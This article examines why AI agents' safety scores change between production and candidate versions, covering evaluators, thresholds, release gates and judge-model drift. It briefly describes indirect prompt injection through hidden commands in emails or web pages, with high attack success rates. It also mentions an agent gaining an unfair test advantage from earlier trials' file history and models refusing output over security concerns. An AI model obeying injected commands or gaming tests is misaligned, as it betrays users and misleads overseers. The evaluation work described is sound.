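# Safety score regressions between pre-production and production versions of an AI agent

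## How a safety score is produced and what can change between versions

A safety score regression occurs when a new version of an AI agent scores worse on a safety evaluation than the version already in use. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a search engine, a mail program or a payments system, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Developers often change their agents by swapping in a newer model, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. Before release, they can run the old and new versions through a set of safety tests and compare the scores. If the new version scores worse, the agent may have become less safe, the measurement may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance, and someone has to decide whether to release it anyway.

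The production version is the agent version that now serves users, and the candidate is the pre-production version that developers propose as its replacement. Promotion is making the candidate the production version, and a gate is a rule that blocks promotion unless the candidate meets stated conditions. Teams compare the candidate's scores with a baseline, which is normally the production version's scores. A regression is a candidate result that is worse than the baseline, which does not necessarily mean that the agent itself got worse.

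### What an agent version consists of

An agent version is one fixed combination of model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, retrieval sources (documents the agent can search), memory and settings. In *Evaluating AI Agents*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, kaiqi (2025) describes a small agent that counts the days to a holiday and emails a greeting card. It uses GPT-4.1, Bing Search, an email connector and a prompt of a few sentences. kaiqi first instructed the agent always to use "the tool" to look up dates, but the agent skipped the search whenever the model already had an answer. kaiqi then named Bing Search in the prompt, without changing the model or tools, and the agent searched consistently.

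A safety score also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an "agent harness" as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and points out that a score for "an agent" always measures the harness and model together.

In Microsoft Foundry, a platform on which companies build, test and run agents, a version is an immutable snapshot of an agent's configuration, and even a single prompt edit counts as a new version. Developers can compare two versions' settings or their answers to identical inputs. By default, Foundry sends all traffic to the newest version, so a new version goes live as soon as someone creates it, even if no one has evaluated it. Developers can prevent this by pinning traffic to an older version or marking the new one as a draft.

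The snapshot stores some components, such as the model deployment, only by name, so they can change while the snapshot stays the same. Microsoft gives the example of a gpt-4o deployment that runs the August 2024 model and, if the owner has chosen automatic updates, switches to the November 2024 model when it becomes available, while keeping the same deployment name. Document indexes and memory stores can also change, since the configuration can point to the same index while people add and delete documents in it. As a result, "version 7" may not behave exactly the same in October as it did in September.

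### From one test case to a pass rate

A hypothetical customer-service agent for an online shop can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. In one test case, a customer who has not proved their identity demands a $180 refund and pastes in a note, supposedly from a manager, approving it.

The test system sends this message to the agent. The agent may call several tools before it answers, and may also ask the customer a question, with a second language model playing the customer if needed. The system stores all messages, tool calls, tool results and the final answer in a transcript. A procedure called the safety evaluator then turns this recorded behaviour into a score. It consists of a judge (a language model that grades behaviour) or a code check, together with a rubric (the written instructions the judge uses to grade) and a threshold.

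Anthropic outlines both kinds of grading for a refund case much like this one. Code can check that the agent called the identity check and that the refund was no more than $100. A judge with a rubric can grade whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Code checks are fast, cheap to run and reproducible, but they fail valid behaviour that their author did not foresee. Judges can handle open-ended behaviour, but their grades vary from run to run and they need to be calibrated against human graders.

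A safety score can depend heavily on which part of the record the evaluator reads. In the sample code of Microsoft's *Evaluate your AI agents*, the evaluator for task adherence (whether the agent follows its instructions) receives the full response with its tool calls, while the evaluator for violent content receives only the message text. Reading only the message text is sensible for violent content, but it would fail badly in the refund case, because an agent could pay out the $180, write that it was unable to help, and pass.

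Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, build their tests to close that gap. Each test case is a triple $\langle g, s_0, V_g \rangle$: a specific violation $g$ to look for, a starting state $s_0$ of the test environment, and a verifier $V_g$, which is a piece of code. Running the agent produces a trajectory $\tau$ (their word for the transcript) and an end state $s_T$, and the verdict is

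$$y = V_g(\tau, s_T) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where 1 means that the violation really happened. The verifier looks for executed actions and their effects on the environment. An agent's statement that it did or did not do something cannot settle the matter, and neither can the mere presence of a malicious instruction in the conversation. A language model writes the starting state and the verifier, but the system records both and replays them unchanged, so every later run of the case starts from the same place and faces the same check.

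Where the evaluator produces a grade instead of a plain yes or no, the threshold does the last step. Foundry's evaluators for harmful content grade severity from 0 to 7, with a default threshold of 3: a response at 3 or below passes, and a response at 4 or above fails. With $n$ test cases, severity $s_i$ for case $i$ and threshold $t$,

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } s_i \le t}{n}, \qquad \text{defect rate} = 1 - \text{pass rate}.$$

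Microsoft advises teams to consider adjusting the threshold $t$ if their domain treats some content as more sensitive. If a team lowers $t$ from 3 to 2, every response at severity 3 changes from a pass to a fail, and the pass rate drops even though the agent hasn't changed.

### What safety evaluators grade

Foundry's catalogue is a fair sample of what teams can score. One group of its evaluators grades the agent's writing for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, copyrighted text, insecure code, and unfounded claims about a person's emotions or membership of a protected group.

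Another group of evaluators grades the agent's actions and requires its tool calls as input. The evaluator for prohibited actions checks behaviour against a policy that the developer has confirmed. Microsoft's suggested taxonomy prohibits some actions outright, such as social scoring. It requires explicit human authorisation for others, such as financial transactions, and disclosure and confirmation for irreversible ones, such as deleting files. The evaluator for sensitive data leakage looks for exposed financial, medical or personal information. Task adherence is partly a measure of quality, since it covers whether the agent reached the user's goal as well as whether it followed the rules in doing so.

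Another test is whether the agent obeys a command that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page it reads with one of its tools, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Foundry's evaluator fails a response that shows manipulated content, intrusion into systems, or unauthorised gathering or alteration of information. Results depend heavily on how much the attacker controls. When Feng and colleagues let the attacker write the user's messages and also tamper with selected tool results, average attack success rates reached 93.9% on four agent frameworks already in production use. A 97% pass rate therefore means little unless you know what the test cases were, because the same agent could score very differently on polite refund requests and on emails containing hidden commands.

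Microsoft hosts the judges for these risk and safety evaluators, so customers can't choose the judge model. In its transparency note, Microsoft names a GPT-4o model as the annotator and announces further releases to improve the annotation, so the scoring method can change on Microsoft's schedule.

### Tests before release and scores from live traffic

Pre-production tests run fixed cases against an agent that no customer is using, but teams also score agents after release. Foundry can continuously evaluate a sample of production traffic, rerun a test set on a schedule to detect drift, and repeat simulated attacks. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a similar service that scores live traces (the stored records of real interactions).

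skohlmeier (2026), in *Generally Available*, the announcement of Foundry's monitoring tools, argues that because the same evaluators run in both settings, a score in testing means the same as a score in production. This is only half right. The grading is the same, but the conversations are not, and the same announcement concedes that real traffic never quite matches the test set. Sampling adds another wrinkle. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) introduced a form of trace sampling that filters for the most informative interactions. That is a good way to find problems and a poor way to estimate how common they are, since a sample rich in trouble will show a lower pass rate than the traffic it came from.

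Simulated tests and live traffic have different limits. Foundry's simulated attacks for prohibited actions and data leakage are single-turn, in English, and use synthetic data. Live traffic has none of these limits, but it comes without known right answers, and failures appear only after a customer has encountered them. Microsoft's *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents* therefore gives the two different purposes, and tells developers to keep the baseline test set unchanged when they compare revisions.

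### What may differ between two scores

A later safety score may differ from an earlier one because of changes to the model, prompt, tools, retrieved data, memory, serving system, test cases, judge, rubric, or threshold, or because of chance. The team makes some of these changes on purpose, but others happen without the team doing anything.

The most obvious thing that can change between versions is the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran coding prompts through successive Claude models and found changes that no one had asked for: Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. In another case, a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent change in the serving system. That may be right, but the checks were small and manual,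 and a single failure on one day fits ordinary variation about as well.

A better-documented example of change around the model comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. On March 26 it shipped a buggy caching optimisation, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy, which, together with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of its code. Users complained, but Anthropic's programming interface, through which other developers reach the models directly, was unaffected. Each change affected a different slice of traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that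 at first it could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. These problems affected quality rather than safety, but changes to the same settings, caches and prompts could also affect a safety score.

Tools can change because of where the agent runs. In Foundry, permissions do not automatically carry over from the project to the published agent, so a lookup that worked in testing may fail for customers. Retrieved data also ages, and skohlmeier notes that an index that was fresh last month may now hold stale or subtly different content. Memory and other leftovers from earlier runs can also affect results. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the file history from earlier trials. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*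 (2026) addresses such drift with a frozen set of regression tests, which a team reruns whenever the model, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or underlying documents change.

A team may change how it measures safety by adding or dropping test cases, editing the rubric or moving the threshold. Code checks can be wrong from the start. One benchmark marked down an answer of 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. Judges also differ, sometimes widely. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that, given the same instructions for reviewing a set of scientific papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

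The remaining cause is chance. An agent that handles a case correctly 75% of the time will get it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time ($0.75^3 \approx 0.42$), and the judge adds further variation. Microsoft therefore recommends running the same evaluation several times. In practice, the causes occur together. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending a web application, reruns old tests after each new request, and 5.2% of the tests that had passed earlier no longer did. Some of those failures came from the automated judge rather than a change in the application.

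### Version 7 and version 8

The invented shop has 400 test cases for its agent. Its team scored production version 7 on them last month and candidate version 8 today.

| | Production version 7 | Candidate version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | old | new |
| System prompt | old wording | reworded |
| Safety evaluator | E1 | E2 |
| When scored | last month | today |
| Failed cases | 12 of 400 | 24 of 400 |
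| Pass rate | 97% | 94% |

The pass rate has fallen by three percentage points, and the number of failures has doubled from 12 to 24. Both figures correctly describe the same change, but they will sound very different in a release meeting. The totals also don't show how many of the old version's 12 failures are among the new version's 24.

The shop's team could have run a more controlled comparison with Foundry's add-on for automated testing on GitHub, which sends the same queries to two agent versions, applies the same evaluators to both and reports whether the difference is within random variation. Instead, the team compared a new score with a stored one, and it now has to decide about version 8 with the numbers it has.

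There are three views on how the safety score should be used. The first is that version 8 should stay out of production until it meets the conditions the team set in advance, because it did worse on a safety test. The second is that the team should check the evaluator before blaming the agent, because E1 and E2 may grade the same behaviour differently. The third is that people who have read the transcripts should be able to overrule the score in either direction, and so should evidence from live use.

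## The case for letting the score block a release

Suppose the shop has promised version 8 for Thursday, and the 94% score comes in on Wednesday afternoon. Anyone who wants to ship can find a reason, perhaps a good one, why the three lost points don't matter. Supporters of a blocking gate want the team to decide whether such a drop matters before anyone knows which release it will delay. A rule the team wrote when no launch was close is harder to argue away than a score that comes in the day before one.

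For medical and clinical-research software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that organisations decide in advance which results block a release and which call for further review, because without such rules "even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice". This is plausible, but it concerns how people behave under pressure, and the paper offers no data on that.

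A gate can also cover changes that seem too small to discuss in a meeting. The risk-based framework would let minor prompt tweaks through with fewer tests, which looks unwise given results from a ticket-sorting assistant. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) compared two prompts for the assistant. The second added policy reminders and guidance on when to escalate a ticket, and the assistant answered faster with it. But the full results show that the share of answers passing the policy check fell, even though the prompt included policy reminders. It dropped from about 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from about 96% to 88% on IT tickets, averaged over three runs of 200 tickets each. The paper discusses speed and sorting accuracy but doesn't mention this drop in its discussion.

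An average can easily hide a drop like this. Maiorano combines several measures, such as policy compliance, cost and response time, into one readiness score,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $m_i$ is a measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w_i$ is its weight. In the weighting for teams that care most about response time, policy has a weight of 0.15, and the weights that apply to tickets add up to 0.90. The policy drop of 0.083 on customer-support tickets therefore lowers $R$ by only $(0.15/0.90) \times 0.083 \approx 0.014$. A team that looked only at $R$ would see a dip of 1.4 points, and the faster answers might cancel even that. For this reason Maiorano's gate also checks policy on its own, and a run that fails on policy cannot pass however high its total is.

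### How an automated gate works

Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift*, part of a training module for developers, describes a complete release gate with sample code.

1. A developer merges a change into the main copy of the code. This starts a pipeline on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically.
2. The pipeline builds the candidate and labels it with the identifier of that code change.
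3. The candidate goes through the test suite. It first faces 20 to 30 easy cases that should always pass, which takes five minutes. If it passes them, it faces the full set of 400 cases, which takes 45 minutes, and in parallel a set of cases that earlier versions once failed.
4. A script loads a file with the baseline's scores and works out the difference for each metric, and separately for each type of interaction, such as returns or order placement.
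5. The script compares each drop with a margin, the largest drop that the team has decided in advance to accept. It ends with exit code 0 if every drop is within its margin and with exit code 1 otherwise. (An exit code is the number a program hands back when it finishes, and anything other than 0 means failure.)
6. The deployment job can start only if the evaluation job has succeeded, so exit code 1 keeps the candidate out of production. The pipeline also stores a report with the old scores, the new scores and the differences.

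In the last step, the sample mistakenly uploads the report after it checks the result. By default, GitHub skips the remaining steps of a job once one has failed, so the report would be missing whenever the gate blocked a release, which is when the team most needs it.

Microsoft's *AdventureWorks Sample Databases* states that Adventure Works, the retailer in the module, is fictitious, so the module's account of a drop from 82% to 77% that monitoring caught in March 2026 is an illustration, not a case history. The module's metrics also mostly measure quality: task completion, goal achievement, conversation coherence and how often the agent resolves the customer's problem. The only clear safety check is a test kept in the suite to catch the return of an old bug that exposed personal data in logs. A team could replace these metrics with safety pass rates for refunds, data leakage and hidden commands,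 and the mechanism would work the same way.

In Microsoft's sample run, the candidate scores worse than the baseline on every metric. Task completion falls from 82% to 80%, goal achievement from 7.8 to 7.6 out of 10, and all four types of interaction lose two or three points. The script still approves the deployment because these drops are within the allowed margins of two points for task completion, 0.3 for goal achievement and five points for each type of interaction. But the code never checks the margin that the text sets for coherence, and customer resolution, which falls by two points, has no margin.

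The baseline can also cause problems. It follows the production version, so it drops whenever a slightly worse candidate is released. Five releases that each lose two points would take task completion from 82% to 72% without any of them being blocked. Microsoft's evaluation tool for Azure DevOps, its build service, uses the first agent on the list as the baseline if the team doesn't name one. A team that listed version 8 before version 7 would get the comparison backwards.

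### Production contracts

Microsoft's sample uses one set of margins for everything. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose a gate that starts from what the application must never get wrong. Their proposal is meant for companies that build on another company's model, which the provider may update without telling them.

The proposal has three parts. A production contract states how the system must behave, with a number for each requirement. A regression suite groups test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times and records which model answered and when. A compatibility gate then compares each category's result with the contract and holds back the update if any category falls short. The team can then adapt the prompt, change the workflow or fall back on another model, and test again.

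An example contract covers an assistant that writes code for backend systems. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones. Its JSON, a data format that other programs read automatically, must be valid 100% of the time. Security violations must stay at 0%. A model that introduced one security hole would fail this contract, no matter how much its database code or other results improved.

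A contract would appeal to the shop because it doesn't depend on last month's score. But version 7 already fails 12 of 400 safety cases, so a zero-tolerance contract covering all 400 would reject the version customers are using now. The team would have to decide which violations it can never accept (presumably paying out $180 to an unidentified customer) and which it can accept at a low rate.

They tried this idea in coding checks on successive Claude models, and they call the trial exploratory. They ran 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output on seven models by hand, through the ordinary web interface, with three to five runs per prompt, and used automated tests where they could. Database and authentication code stayed stable between models, while results on the JSON tasks changed more, which supports their view that risks need separate scores. But they don't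 publish pass rates by category or describe the gate accepting or rejecting an actual update. The trial therefore shows that a small team can write such a contract and find changes with it, but not that the gate makes good decisions.

In one of their findings, however, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON for a prompt with missing data, while three newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns. That might be a regression under a contract about format but an improvement under one about security, and the gate will apply whichever rule the team wrote down.

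### Removing safety rules on purpose

A more direct way to test a gate is to break the agent deliberately and see whether the gate detects it. Maiorano did this with the ticket-sorting assistant, which ran on GPT-4.1. The assistant sorted 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets with its normal prompt, then again after Maiorano removed key safety rules from the prompt. The policy check looks for violations such as asking a user for a password.

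| | Support tickets, normal prompt | Support tickets, rules removed | IT tickets, normal prompt | IT tickets, rules removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pass rate | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| Correctly sorted | 0.283 | 0.350 | 0.383 | 0.400 |
| Workflow success | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |

The policy pass rate fell by 0.97 on support tickets and by 0.93 on IT tickets, and the gate rejected the altered prompt both times. Sorting accuracy rose slightly, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have released an assistant that failed the policy check on every ticket. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a separate safety gate. The drop in workflow success is not further evidence, because a ticket with a policy violation cannot count as a success.

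The zeros are a bit strange, though, because an assistant that no longer has a rule against asking for passwords would be very unlikely to ask for one on all 120 tickets. Some of the fall may come from how the check reads the assistant's output, but it is hard to tell because Maiorano's error tables don't list which rules the answers broke.

Maiorano also tested a subtler change, a prompt that skewed how the assistant sorted tickets. On support tickets, the policy pass rate fell by 0.08 and the gate rejected the prompt, although sorting accuracy and workflow success had improved. On IT tickets, the policy pass rate fell by only 0.02, which is five violations instead of four in about 60 tickets. Workflow success fell by 0.03, or about two tickets, and the gate rejected this prompt as well.

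The gate caught all four planted faults, but a gate that rejected every candidate would have done the same. Maiorano didn't test the gate on a harmless change, such as a reworded greeting, or on a second run of the normal prompt, so we can't tell how often it would reject harmless candidates. It might do so often, since it rejects a candidate over one more violation and two fewer successes.

### Four weeks with a gate

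The companion study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026), follows a gate through ordinary development. The system was a marketing assistant with eight specialised agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was still in internal testing, with no outside customers. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, each merge into the main code triggered an automated test, and the study analyses 38 runs. The question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the team found new problems.

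The gate set a target for each of five measures:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without problems | at least 80% |
| Context kept over several turns | at least 90% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers with sources, where the task needs them | at least 80% |

A build that met all five targets got a "promote". If any measure fell below 70% of its target, the gate gave a "rollback", which here meant rejecting the build outright. Anything in between got a "hold", and engineers had to look at it. The safety target was 95%, so the rollback threshold for safety was $0.7 \times 95\% = 66.5\%$. Version 8 of the shop's agent, which scored 94% on safety, would get a hold.

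The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and flagged two for rollback. Those two were the first runs of the study, and both failed because only 50% of the answers that needed sources had them. Neither failed on safety. Maiorano also recalculated all 38 decisions with one measure left out at a time. Both flagged builds would have gone through without the measure for sources, but leaving out the safety measure changed none of the decisions.

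In the study's table of runs, the safety score was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios, 98% in all four runs with 88, and 96% in all eight runs with 106. Over four weeks of development, it changed only when the test suite did. Perhaps none of the releases affected safety, or perhaps the tests were too coarse to detect a change. Either way, the study provides good evidence that a gate can stop a build with missing sources, but almost none about a gate that acts on a falling safety score. When the suite grew from 88 to 106 scenarios, the score fell from 98% to 96%, which would have looked like a regression to anyone who compared the two numbers.

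The gate also let through answers that a reader might not accept. Maiorano gave 60 test cases, 40 that had passed the automated checks and 20 that had failed, to two people and to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 passes, more than a fifth, because the answers broke off, invented product features, evaded the question or came in the wrong language. It accepted 13 of the 20 failures, many of which had failed only because they took too long, which the text doesn't show. Because the gate and the judge were partly measuring different things, the 9 rejections matter more than the low overall agreement.

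Maiorano adds that no build that passed the gate led to a rollback in later runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those runs used the same kind of checks and involved no customers who could report problems.

The study supports the claim that a team has time to test every change. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each additional scenario added about six seconds. At that rate the shop's 400 cases would take 40 minutes, so running time is a poor excuse for skipping the gate on a small prompt edit.

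### Where to set the limit

Removing the safety rules had a very large effect, while version 8 has only 12 more failures than version 7 in 400 cases. A gate that catches large drops may be useless for small ones, either because it misses real drops of a few points or because it keeps blocking releases when safety hasn't declined. The closest evidence comes from the skewed prompt on IT tickets, where a very small drop did trigger the gate, but nobody can say whether it should have.

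The gate's usefulness then depends on where the team sets the limit. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li write that they relied on "intuitive thresholds" without statistical calibration. They also found that the same prompt could pass every check in one run and fail in another. They warn that strict limits may produce many false alarms and that lenient ones may hide serious regressions. A developer has a fair complaint if a limit chosen by intuition blocks their release.

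Supporters of the gate can reply that a team can base the limit on measurement. It can run the same agent version several times, see how much the score varies, and set the margin above that. Microsoft's rule is to block at a drop of two points if identical runs differ by about one point in either direction. If the shop's scores were that steady, the gate would stop version 8. *AgentAssay* (2026) builds this idea into the gate. The team sets a minimum pass rate $\theta$ and the smallest regression $\delta$ that it wants the tests to detect. The gate deploys the candidate if the whole suite passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, and blocks it if the suite fails. If the result is inconclusive or the coverage is too low, it sends the decision to a person. This answers much of the complaint about arbitrary limits, since the gate no longer has to treat a doubtful result as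 a failure.

The argument about averages is a reason to split the tests into categories, but doing so makes calibration harder. If the shop divides its 400 cases evenly among eight kinds of risk, each category has 50 cases, and a single failure moves its score by two points. Microsoft's two-point rule would then be far too sensitive, and the shop would need a wider margin for each category or many more cases.

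Repeated runs show which drops in the score are too small to detect, but somebody still has to decide which larger drops are acceptable and how many wrongful refunds the shop should tolerate. The runs also measure how much the score varies when the evaluator stays the same. The shop changed evaluators, so even with a carefully calibrated two-point margin, it would be comparing scores from two different evaluators.

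## The case for checking the evaluator before blaming the agent

Replacing an evaluator's judge with a newer model or rewording its rubric can change the safety score even when the agent stays the same. Supporters of checking the evaluator first argue that the shop should find out how the switch from E1 to E2 affected its scores before looking for faults in version 8. Otherwise, its developers may spend a week repairing a prompt that was fine.

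A little arithmetic shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an agent commits real violations in $V$ of $n$ test cases. The judge catches a share $h$ of them and wrongly fails a share $f$ of the harmless cases. The expected number of failures is then

$$F = hV + f(n - V).$$

Suppose versions 7 and 8 each commit 10 real violations in 400 cases, and E1 and E2 each catch 8 of them. If E1 wrongly fails 1% of the harmless cases, it reports about 12 failures. If E2 wrongly fails 4%, it reports about 24. These match the shop's two results, even though both versions are equally safe in this example.

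### Three judges and their successors

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on replacing a judge. Old and new versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and no provider can quietly alter, scored the same research proposals. The proposals came from a fixed pool of 348, based on machine-learning conference submissions that had scores from human reviewers. The prompt and settings also stayed the same, so any lasting difference between the scores had to come from the judge. Zhang and Yang fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting each stage's scores.

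Their anchor set had 48 proposals: 12 clean, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary. They then checked the results on a wider pool of 220 proposals, or 300 for Mistral. Shifts in the table are in units of standard deviation (SD), so a shift of 0.3 is a bit under a third of the typical spread of scores.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchor set | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
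| Shift on the wider pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed proposals | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The Qwen result shows that newer judges are not always stricter. Gemma got stricter on the anchor set, but its shift on the wider pool was small enough that it could be zero, so Zhang and Yang call the direction of that shift only suggestive.

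The Mistral result is the most worrying. The new version gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones, which the old version had failed to do. Only its final score had become uninformative. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but it remained much narrower than the old version's. On 48 pieces of code, the new version's scores did not converge on one value, although they were 0.79 SD more lenient than the old version's.

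The newer judges may score differently because they know more, in which case giving both versions the same information should narrow the gap. Zhang and Yang tried this with Qwen and Gemma by attaching identical fact sheets to the proposals. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts shrank it at least as much as relevant ones. A language model extracted the facts, so better facts from human experts might still help.

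Switching to another company's judge usually disrupted results more than upgrading within a family. Across twelve cross-company pairs, average scores moved by up to 1.6 SD, and the two judges disagreed on whether to accept a proposal in up to 59% of cases.

### Three kinds of failure and their remedies

Zhang and Yang describe a judge of version $v$ as a function that turns an item $x$ into a score:

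$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\right).$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of assessments of the item, such as how sound and novel it is. The weights $w_v$ set how much each assessment counts, $b_v$ is a fixed offset, and $g_v$ converts the total into the reported score. A new version can change the weights, the offset or the conversion, and each change needs its own remedy.

If only the offset $b_v$ changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient with everything, and the items stay in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this a moved origin, and Qwen is mainly an example of it. The remedy is to calibrate by using the anchor set to work out how old scores convert into new ones.

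If the weights $w_v$ change, some items change rank. Gemma's new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Calibration can't fix this, because two proposals with the same old score may get different scores from the new judge. The team has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.

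If $g_v$ goes flat, nearly every item gets the same score. Mistral lost resolution in this way, and the only safe remedy is to withhold the new judge. In a safety evaluation, this failure could look like an excellent result, because a judge that gave every response a 2 on Foundry's severity scale, where anything up to 3 passes, would report a 100% pass rate.

Real judges don't fit these classes perfectly. Even with Qwen, some proposals changed rank more than they did when the same version scored them twice. Calibration could correct most of Qwen's average shift if Zhang and Yang fitted it on enough representative proposals, but a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. The shop could perhaps correct its overall pass rate this way, but it still wouldn't know which of the 24 failures were real.

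### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a test for a team to run before it trusts a new judge. Both versions of the judge grade the anchor set repeatedly, which takes about 200 calls, each requesting one score. The team then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the new judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores land on one value, or if it separates clean from flawed items by less than 0.30, the team should not use it.
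2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a second run, the team should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of the anchors? If so, the team should calibrate.

They tested the audit on two pairs of commercial models that were not used to design it. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor set, and their accept-or-reject decisions differed in 12.5% of cases, so the audit indicated that calibration was needed. On the wider pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of decisions differed, which calibration reduced to 19%. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model, and the audit again indicated that calibration was needed.

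These trials are encouraging, but they tested only part of the audit. Zhang and Yang had fixed limits in advance for the first and third questions, though they wrote them down after seeing much of their own data. Under a literal reading of the second question, both Qwen and the GPT pair would have needed rescoring, since in each case the versions agreed with each other less than with themselves. A team could reasonably adopt the three questions but set its own limits.

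The audit takes little effort, but choosing the anchors takes some care. About 24 were enough for judges that worked properly, as long as the set mixed clean and flawed items. When Zhang and Yang drew eight at random, 62% of the draws could not be used to answer the first question. The shop would need transcripts of both clear violations and harmless behavior from its own kind of work, because Mistral's new version failed on proposals but worked adequately on code.

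### Upgrades in search and essay grading

Search engineers use LLM judges to grade how well a passage answers a query. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the prompts fixed, upgraded the model behind them and compared its grades with human ones. With the UMBRELA prompt, which asks for a grade directly, upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one test collection and from 60% to 39% on another.

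Yu and colleagues report that this upgrade lost 28% of the older model's correct judgments, but that figure must be too low. The older model was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments could lower agreement by at most 16 points. Agreement fell by about 21. The 28% makes sense only as a share of all judgments, which would mean the upgrade lost nearly half of the correct ones.

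Other upgrades did much less damage. On the same measure, the step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3%. The prompt mattered as well. With EXAM, which has the judge work through a list of questions about each passage, the GPT upgrade lost 11.5%, and overall agreement with the human grades rose. Part of the trouble with EXAM resembles Mistral's collapse. Among the judgments that newer Gemini Flash versions got wrong after an older version had got them right, 18% came with sound reasoning and a final grade that contradicted it. (Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of those versions, sorted these errors, including its own, and people checked only 50 of them.)

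*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading, seems at first to count against this case. It tested for "silent drift", in which a new version of a judge grades more harshly or leniently while its agreement with human graders stays the same. Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis before collecting the data, which refuted it.

The test used 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of model versions.

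| Version change | Shift in average mark | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter | fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points stricter | fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient | rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | 71 points stricter | unclear |

All five changes moved the marks by more than chance would explain. The hypothesis that this drift would be silent failed, because agreement with the human marks also changed in four of the five cases. A school that regraded the same essays after the second Sonnet upgrade would have seen its students' marks fall by 133 points.

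The result weakens the version of the argument that says a team could never notice such a change. A team that regularly compares its judge with human labels would probably notice if it used a suitable measure. Correlation alone would not be enough, because the twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. He reached every model through one hosting service, so some of the shifts may come from the service's software rather than from the models.

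### What happens with safety judges

None of these three studies used a safety evaluator. Their evaluators graded research proposals, code, search results and essays, and an evaluator that grades essays more harshly after an upgrade might treat a leaked password exactly as before. Research on safety evaluators has mostly tested the effects of rewording the evaluator's instructions or switching to a different company's model.

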